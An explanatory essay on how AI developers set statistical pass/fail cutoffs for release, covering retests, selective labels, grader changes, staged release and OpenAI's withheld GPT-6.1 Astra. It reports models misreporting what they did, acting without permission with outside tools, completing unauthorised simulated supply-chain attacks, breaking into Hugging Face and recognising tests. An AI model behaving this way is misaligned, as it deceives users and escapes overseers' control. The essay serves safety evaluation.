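Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test, as it does on the 3,000-task test. If the developer lets it take five independent tests and accepts any pass, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%.

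Retests also help safe models, raising the share that pass from 74% on the first attempt to nearly all within five. But because a false pass carries a much larger loss than a false fail, the expected loss rises from 0.48 with one attempt to 1.13 with five. With four or more attempts, failing every candidate would give a lower expected loss.

The extra tests do this damage only because the developer ignores the failed ones. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on deciding how long to run evaluations of language models, relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the data and the prior, not on the rule for ending data collection. The developer can therefore pool the results of all the tests. Suppose a model commits one violation in each of four 3,000-task tests and none in the fifth. Four violations in 15,000 tasks give a likelihood ratio of 0.014, and the model should pass. If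 it had committed three violations in each of the first four tests, it would almost certainly be unsafe, even with a clean fifth test.

This reasoning holds only if the model stays the same throughout and earlier results do not affect which tasks are chosen. Repeated tasks also provide less evidence than new ones.

### Changing the model between tests

When a model fails, developers usually try to fix it. The 10% base rate doesn't apply to the fixed model, because about 29% of the models that fail the 3,000-task test are unsafe. If the fix works on half of those, about 14% of the fixed models are unsafe, and each fixed model needs about 2,400 clean tasks to pass. If the fix does nothing, each needs about 3,350, so a clean result on a new 3,000-task test isn't enough.

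A developer could instead discard the failed model and train another by a different method. The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares this with training a model to pass the test. In its example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models pass the test while 90% of misaligned ones fail. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule. If the developer trains a model to pass, the chance is probably still about 10%, because a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass without making it aligned.

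The 50% figure follows exactly from the assumptions, but the 10% figure is a judgement about how training would go, as the post acknowledges. It also acknowledges that developers usually use earlier scores to choose the next idea rather than picking one at random. This makes the process a little more like training on the test.

A reader of the post objected that the ideas are likely to succeed or fail together. If so, the number of attempts matters. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten models fail before one passes, the failures are evidence that none of the ideas work, and the chance falls to about 19%.

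A forum post written in reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some safety measures are more useful in training and others are more useful kept out of it, and that what a developer leaves out determines how well it can measure alignment afterwards. Training a model not to overstep is an obvious way to make it safer, but the developer can't also use those training tasks as evidence that the training worked.

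### Counting attempts and hiding the test

A developer can also fit its models to a test without training on it, by keeping whichever changes improve the score. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied this in AI systems that repeatedly modify a program and test it on the same data. Some changes look like improvements because the system picked the best of several, ran many tests, or adapted later changes to earlier results.

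Sun and colleagues' method gives the system only a yes or no on whether it may adopt each change, and divides a fixed allowance for error among all the decisions that could arise. They tried it on a program that classifies types of forest cover, over 200 rounds with up to eight proposed changes in each. None of the changes adopted under their method failed to improve results on separate data, compared with up to 20.7% under other methods, and the final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. These were tests of capability, but the same statistics apply to a safety test.

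The developer in the running case could apply this idea by accepting a total false-pass rate of 5% over all attempts and allocating half of it to the first attempt, a sixth to the second and a twelfth to the third. A candidate would then need about 3,690 clean tasks on the first attempt, 4,790 on the second and 5,480 on the third. A safe model's chance of a clean result would also fall, from 69% on the first attempt to 58% on the third.

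If the developer learns only that a candidate model failed, it can reuse the same hidden tasks to test the next candidate, because it has no details to fit that model to. In practice, it will want to read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. It should then move those tasks into its training or development set and write new ones for the next test.

A hidden test becomes unreliable sooner when it reports many scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) found that, with a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for accurate results grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but with enough criteria it can grow with the square root. For 10,000 submissions, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100. The square-root growth is a worst case involving deliberate attacks, but a safety suite that gives developers separate scores for dozens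 of behaviours still reveals much more than one that gives a single pass or fail.

None of this works unless the developer fixes the cutoff, the test length and the maximum number of attempts before the first run, and logs every run, including those it abandons. Otherwise it can stop a test that is going badly, call it a trial run and start again.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also learn more about a borderline model by releasing it to a few users first. This reduces the harm from a false pass, but only if the developer watches the results and is ready to withdraw the model.

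On the earlier estimates, a false pass costs $9 million and a false fail $140,000, a ratio of about 64. If the developer permanently restricts the model to 5% of tasks, the harm from an unsafe model and the benefit of a safe one both fall by 95%, so the ratio stays the same.

Now suppose the 5% release is a two-week trial that leads to full release if it goes well. An unsafe model commits about 45 more violations a day than a safe one, which cost $63,000 over the trial. Reviewers check 10,000 of the trial's transcripts and stop the release if they find four or more violations. This rule stops 99% of unsafe models. The remaining 1% cause $9 million of harm each, which adds about $93,000 to the average cost of a false pass into the trial, bringing it to about $156,000. A false fail still costs $140,000, because holding back a safe model delays its full release as well. The ratio of false-pass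 cost to false-fail cost is now about 1.1.

With a 10% base rate, a model can then enter the trial if its likelihood ratio is below about 8. On the 3,000-task test, this raises the cutoff from one violation to three. For full release, the model still has to meet the stricter limit for a ratio of 64.

The calculation assumes that harm builds up gradually and that reviewers can recognise it. If a single violation could cause an irreversible disaster, a small trial makes the disaster less likely, but withdrawing the model afterwards won't undo it. Developers also can't stage a release of open weights this way, because they can't withdraw the weights once they are released.

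### Nobody sees what a failed model would have done

Incidents after release may reveal a false pass, but a false fail normally goes undetected because the developer never releases the model. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it in bail decisions, where courts want to predict whether defendants will commit another crime before trial but can fully observe this only for those they release. Similarly, doctors may confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they select for further tests. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that judging a diagnostic model on those patients alone can substantially misstate its accuracy.

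The record of released models can make a useless test look good. If only 1% of candidates are unsafe and the developer decides each release by tossing a coin, about 99% of the models it releases will be safe. It will never find out that nearly all the models it held back were safe too. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, reviewed a formal model of this problem in human judgement. In that model, people can become and remain overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions, because the outcomes they see are mostly good for other reasons.

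A developer that assumes every failed model was unsafe also gets its error rates wrong. If a test has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-fail rate, and 10% of models are unsafe, 180 of 1,000 candidates fail, half of them safe. The other ten unsafe models pass and cause incidents. Counting all 180 failures as unsafe, the developer would calculate a sensitivity of 95%, a false-fail rate of zero and a base rate of 19%, overestimating both the test's accuracy and the share of models that are unsafe.

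Missing outcomes also tend to make the cutoff stricter. Users and journalists can point to each false pass, but no incident ever shows that the cutoff was too strict. Commercial pressure favours a looser cutoff because every fail delays a product, but this pressure is just as strong when the fail was correct.

An incident alone is weak evidence that the cutoff is wrong. Even if every input used to set the cutoff is correct, a developer that tests 20 candidates with the 3,000-task test has about a 10% chance of passing at least one unsafe model. The developer should compare the number of false passes with the number it expected, and check whether the incident changes its estimates of the base rate, the consequences of errors or the test's sensitivity.

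Automatically updating the rule using outcomes from released models can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the decision-maker accepts only one type of case and sees outcomes only for that type, all of them good. Retraining on those outcomes pushes the rule to the most extreme value allowed, regardless of how the rejected cases would have turned out.

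The best remedy is to find out what happens to some of the rejected candidates. A medical school in Houston did this by accident in 1979, when the state legislature made it admit 50 applicants it had already rejected, largely because of their interviews. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports that by the end of their training and a further year of practice, these students had done about as well as the others. If the school had trained only its first choices, it might not have learned that its interviews were failing to identify better students.

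An AI developer has safer ways to get the same information. It can replay past traffic to a failed model and grade the replies without showing them to users. OpenAI replayed traffic this way to forecast its models' behaviour before release. The developer can also let its own staff use the model under close supervision, though their tasks will differ from customers'. For models that narrowly fail, it can run a limited trial, which is less risky than it sounds because about 93% of the models with exactly one violation are safe.

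The developer should randomly select which failed models to follow up within each group, since picking the ones that look safest would lead it to overestimate the number of false fails. If it investigates 18 of 180 failed models and finds that nine are unsafe, it can estimate that 90 of the 180 are. But the 95% interval for the unsafe share runs from about 26% to 74%, and most developers have far fewer than 180 failed models. Longer tests on each failed model will usually be more informative than statistics about the group.

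### Cutoffs inherited from an earlier model or grader

Developers often keep a cutoff when they replace the model or the grader. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The paper's language model predicted the outcomes of a simulated robot's attempts to push a cube past an obstacle. The robot went ahead only if the predicted probability of an accident was at most 0.23, the best cutoff for the original model.

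Shi and colleagues then trained the model further on comparisons showing which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. The new model gave higher accident probabilities but ranked the situations by risk about as well as before. With the old cutoff, the robot wrongly refused to act in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. Raising the cutoff to between 0.42 and 0.46 removed the increase. But the researchers needed the true accident rates to find those values, and the comparisons were supposed to make those rates unnecessary.

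The old cutoff also cut wrongly approved pushes from 3.7% to zero. When the researchers penalised accidents much more heavily, the new model did better in some runs than one trained on the same comparisons without the distortion. The result comes from one model and one simulated task. Shi and colleagues did not test whether such training can also make a model underestimate risk, which would be the more dangerous error for a release decision.

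A new grader can cause errors in either direction. The forum post *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different at 60% sensitivity than at 99%. If there are no false flags, the true failure rate is 5% in the first case and 3% in the second. In the running case, suppose reviewers check every flag and the developer replaces a grader that catches 90% of violations with one that catches 60%. The number of clean tasks needed for a pass rises from about 2,120 to 3,180, so even a clean 3,000-task test can no longer justify a pass. If the new grader instead applies a broader definition that adds 2 minor violations per 10,000 tasks, and reviewers accept that definition, the share of safe models that fail rises from 26% to 59%.

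When the grader or the model changes, the developer can keep the same limit on the probability that a released model is unsafe, about 2%, because that limit depends only on the cost ratio. But it has to recalculate the number of violations that corresponds to the limit. If the grader has changed, the developer can run the old and new graders on the same stored transcripts, have people label the transcripts on which the graders disagree and a sample of the rest, and calculate the new error rates. If the model has changed, the developer can rerun the test on a new positive control built from the new model, and check again how test results compare with behaviour in use.

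Recalibration takes a lot of labelled data when the limit on harmful items is low. Messoudi and Mansar calculate that, for a 5% limit and 90% confidence, a developer must check at least 45 accepted items, with no errors among them, before it can certify a cutoff. Their formula gives 2,302 items for a 0.1% limit at the same confidence. The certificate holds only while new items resemble the labelled ones, so they recommend recalibrating periodically if the inputs change.

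The developer should finish recalibrating before it tests the next candidate. If it waits until a model has failed and then finds reasons why the old cutoff was too strict, it is giving that model another attempt.

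## How developers and regulators set the bar

To prove to others that it fixed its cutoff before testing, a developer must publish the cutoff. Outsiders also need to know which behaviour the test measured, which cost ratio and base rate the developer assumed, how many tasks it ran, and whether earlier test results predicted behaviour after release. When OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 because of how it behaved in tests, the company named the behaviours but said little about the rest.

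### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. According to a Wall Street Journal interview carried by Mint with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor on deception and "scope authorization", the behaviour tested in the running case. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

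CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement from Jain that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two behaviours. It had improved on "laziness", which is giving up or doing too little when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. An agent that stops to ask at every obstacle will rarely exceed its scope, but it will get little done.

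In the running case, a false fail costs more if the new model is less lazy, because users lose more when the developer delays it. A two-week delay cost $140,000 when the new model was worth one cent more per task than the old one, and the cost ratio was about 64. At two cents more, the ratio would drop to 32, and the developer should still fail the model for one violation in 3,000 tasks. The developer should pass it with one violation only if it is worth at least about five cents more per task.

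The trade-off explains overstepping better than it explains deception. A model can persist through obstacles and still report truthfully what it did, so a developer shouldn't accept less honesty in exchange for more persistence. Averaging all the behavioural scores could hide the drop in honesty, but separate cutoffs have problems too. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) said his team at Anthropic had struggled to combine thresholds for separate skills into an argument it could defend.

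Jain gave no test names, scores or numerical cutoff in the interview or the statement. It is also unclear whether the bar was a fixed limit or a comparison with the previous model. If each model were allowed to misbehave up to 10% more often than the last, the misbehaviour rate could rise 2.6-fold over ten releases. Kaur's audit of test suites showed that a comparison also takes more test runs than a fixed limit.

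Developers normally publish a model's test results in a system card, a document released with the model. OpenAI's *Safety* news page for 7 October to 9 November 2026 lists a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra but nothing for GPT-6.1 Astra, a model in the same series. If developers publish cards only for models they release, outsiders never see the results that led to a fail, so they can't tell how close a failed model came to passing or whether the developer applied the same cutoff to the next one.

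Outsiders have a misbehaviour rate for the released GPT-6 Astra but no cutoff to judge it against. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, which used a simulation to test whether models would attack software supply chains without permission. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, so the 29.2% rate doesn't predict how it will behave in use. The comparison suggests GPT-6 Astra was worse than the earlier model, but it doesn't show whether either should have passed.

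### Who should make the decision

The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of OpenAI's decision to scrap the model but objects that OpenAI made the decision itself. Jackson argues that a company has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and that competitors may take advantage of any delay. Some users responded to the decision by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

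CBS News quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, who takes the opposite view that AI companies should manage safety risks themselves. Companies know their models best and can test them earliest, which is a reason for them to run the tests but not to choose the cost ratio. A regulator could set the ratio and leave the testing to the company.

OpenAI made its decision a day before its annual developer conference, which is some evidence that a company can resist commercial pressure. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI has a stable cutoff, because it also followed a summer of security incidents. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the same model would have failed in a year with fewer incidents.

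*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society about thresholds for AI. In autumn 2024, they rated their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with researchers and the people affected (1.08). Some respondents cautioned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. This matters less for the cost ratio than for the test, because people can judge how bad a harm is without knowing how to measure it.

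The experts were more willing to let companies check their own results (0.79), though they preferred accredited third parties (1.28). OpenAI has taken a step towards outside checking. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi describes agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside organisations that will examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

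The post welcomes the agreements but criticises them for falling short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. The first assessments also focus on models in training and internal use, so they may reveal little about how OpenAI sets its release cutoff.

### Capability thresholds and behavioural cutoffs

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after it crossed a capability threshold, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it missed a bar for behaviour. The decisions are consistent because the two cutoffs measured different things. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Reaching that level required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards but did not rule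 out a release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company decides whether to accept severe risks. The company divides most of these risks into three tiers and decides in advance which test results may indicate that a model has reached a new tier. The published tiers are described in words. For example, a model is in the second tier for loss of control if it can do the work of an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection.

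A low tier is therefore no evidence that a model stays within its authority. A weak agent that can't hide anything might still delete a user's files in 1 of 100 tasks. The tiers mention unauthorised action, but they measure a model's potential for it. OpenAI also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

The word "pass" can also mislead, because a model passes some of OpenAI's capability evaluations by demonstrating a dangerous skill. OpenAI notes that passing these evaluations doesn't prove that a model has reached a threshold.

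The framework mainly concerns disasters. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The false pass in the running case cost $9 million, spread over about 90,000 small violations, so it would probably not count. A developer could comply fully with such a framework without having a cutoff for ordinary overstepping.

Even for catastrophic risks, OpenAI combines test results with expert opinion, attempts by specialists to break the model's safeguards, and other evidence to reach what it calls a "holistic judgment". It does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it can reduce that risk.

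This framework is also OpenAI's public summary of how it complies with the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, so it shows how one developer interprets the Code's provisions on accepting risk. OpenAI reviews each risk against its tiers, adds a "safety margin", and records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. As an example of a margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It does not specify a general size for the margin.

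A developer can put a number on the margin for a behavioural cutoff. In the running case, a model needs 1,905 clean tasks to pass at a cost ratio of 50. If the developer doubled the ratio to 100 to allow for errors in its estimates, the model would need 2,675. An outsider could check a margin stated this way and see if the developer quietly reduced it.

Other developers' policies also rely on judgement. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy, since rewritten, as requiring an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. When a Google DeepMind model reached an "alert threshold", internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council would review and approve a response plan.

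METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares earlier policies from the three companies. All the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards were inadequate, and included evaluations meant to bring out a model's full capabilities. Such evaluations are poorly suited to estimating how often a model misbehaves, because that requires tasks that resemble normal use.

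### Safety cases for training

A release cutoff doesn't protect anyone from harm a model causes before release. According to Mint, many of the publicly known incidents of 2026 involved models that OpenAI never intended to release. On the day it announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed rules for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

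OpenAI would like this documentation to become a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal to work towards, because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

In the review process that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. The run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert during training.

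The veto works like parallel testing, in which failing any one test is enough to fail overall. Suppose each of three reviewers would stop 60% of unsafe runs and 5% of safe ones. If they judged independently, together they would stop 94% of unsafe runs and 14% of safe ones. But they all read the same document, so all three could miss a flaw that it leaves out.

A safety case can justify a looser cutoff by showing that something other than the model's good behaviour limits the harm. If a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) prevented 90% of the harm from a false pass, the cost ratio in the running case would fall from 50 to 5, and on the 3,000-task test the developer should fail models at two violations instead of one. If the sandbox prevented only half of the harm, the ratio would be 25 and the right cutoff would still be one violation. OpenAI has reason to be careful with such estimates.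 Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

The proposal does include one kind of behavioural cutoff. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run. Monitoring this is sensible, but if the threshold counts what models say about being tested, training models to stay below it might only teach them not to mention tests.

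The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines don't cover deployment. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A fixed rule about which decisions go to these two bodies would make the reviews harder to avoid.

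### Fixed numbers or judgement

Supporters of numerical cutoffs argue that outsiders can check them and that they are harder to relax under pressure. Suppose a developer announces that it will fail any model with at least one violation in 3,000 tasks, and its new model commits one. Managers can't excuse the violation as minor without openly changing the rule. If the announced standard were an "extremely high bar", they could persuade themselves that the model had cleared it.

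The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay within them (1.44). Of the survey's 98 statements, the one with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Respondents gave much weaker support to expressing thresholds as numbers or ranges (0.62), and about a third were neutral on this.

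Numbers can also be hard to verify. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for shared limits on AI capability, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't check them because they come from internal code. Its chief scientist acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure how often a model oversteps. A count such as violations per 3,000 tasks would be more useful for a release decision if an outside evaluator could repeat the test.

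Opponents object that publishing a cutoff encourages developers to game the test. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and the experts agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to this (1.20). A developer could train its model on tasks like those in the test until the violations disappeared in the test but not elsewhere. Keeping the tasks secret and limiting retests make this harder, and the developer can still publish the cutoff. It also has an incentive to game an unpublished cutoff, because its own staff know what it is.

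A numerical cutoff can also go out of date. If a model's use grows from one million tasks a day to ten million, a "safe" model will overstep about 1,000 times a day, as often as the unsafe model did before. A change in the base rate can also make the old cutoff wrong. Written policies go out of date too, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August.

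The developer can deal with ageing by fixing the method, updating its inputs on a schedule and recalculating the number of violations each time.

The third objection is that a cutoff throws information away. On the 3,000-task test, a model with one violation has a 7% chance of being unsafe and a model with three has an 88% chance, yet both fail. This is a good reason to publish the full result along with the verdict, but a weaker reason to abandon the cutoff, since the developer still has to choose between release and delay.

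Schuett and colleagues' respondents agreed that a company should examine a model further if its estimated risk is above the threshold (an average of 1.49), but they had no strong opinion on whether that alone should block its release (0.00), mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. The survey is limited evidence for behavioural cutoffs because it dealt mostly with thresholds for computing power, capability and risk, and didn't include a direct question about whether thresholds are the right tool. The respondents' doubts about risk estimates also apply less to a count of violations, because a developer can measure violations but often can't measure the chance of a catastrophe.

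A compromise is to let judgement override the cutoff in one direction only. Suppose reviewers look at other evidence after the 3,000-task test. In the second row of the table, they can stop models that passed, and they stop half of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. In the third row, they can release models that failed, and they release half of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones.

| Rule | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that fail | Expected loss |
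|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff alone | 5% | 26% | 0.48 |
| Reviewers may stop models that passed | 2.5% | 30% | 0.39 |
| Reviewers may release models that failed | 14% | 13% | 0.84 |

Letting reviewers release models that failed the evaluation does more harm than good here, even though the reviewers are right far more often than wrong. It would help only if they released fewer than about 1 in 40 of the unsafe models that failed. Commercial pressure to release models would make this harder.

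A developer that follows this compromise treats the cutoff as a minimum standard. It can hold back a model that passes if something else looks wrong, but it can release a model that fails only after gathering new evidence under rules it set in advance. If false passes did much less harm relative to false fails, the case for letting reviewers overturn a fail would be stronger.

### A checklist for reading a published pass

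If a developer announces that its new agent "committed no violations in 500 tests of unauthorised actions and met our safety bar", a reader can ask the following questions.

1. Did the test measure how often the agent oversteps, or only whether it has a dangerous capability?
2. What counted as a violation, and who graded the transcripts? "No violations" might mean that the grader ignored edits to comments, or that it missed a tenth of the real violations.
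3. What was the cutoff, and when did the developer set it? A dated document from before the test is good evidence. "Our safety bar" could mean anything.
4. How many independent tasks did the agent complete? Even 500 independent tasks without a violation can only rule out rates above about 0.6%, and an unsafe model from the running case would get through them 61% of the time. If the tests were 50 scenarios in ten wordings each, they could be worth as few as 50.
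5. Which cost ratio and base rate would justify the pass? With a base rate of 10%, an agent with this result still has about a 6.6% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it makes sense only if a false pass is less than about 14 times as bad as a false fail.
6. Did the developer run the test on a model known to overstep, and did the test catch it?
7. Could the agent tell that it was being tested? Look for an experiment that lowered its awareness and repeated the test.
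8. Have earlier results from this test matched conduct after release? The comparison should cover the same behaviour and the software that users will have.
9. How many attempts did the agent have, and what changed between them? If the developer gave an unsafe model three separate attempts at 500 tasks and reported only the best, the model would have a 94% chance of a clean result.
10. Who outside the company checked the result, and what were they free to publish? An evaluator that saw only a summary can confirm very little.
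11. What would make the developer withdraw the agent? The announcement should give a violation rate in real use that would trigger withdrawal, and name whoever is watching for it.
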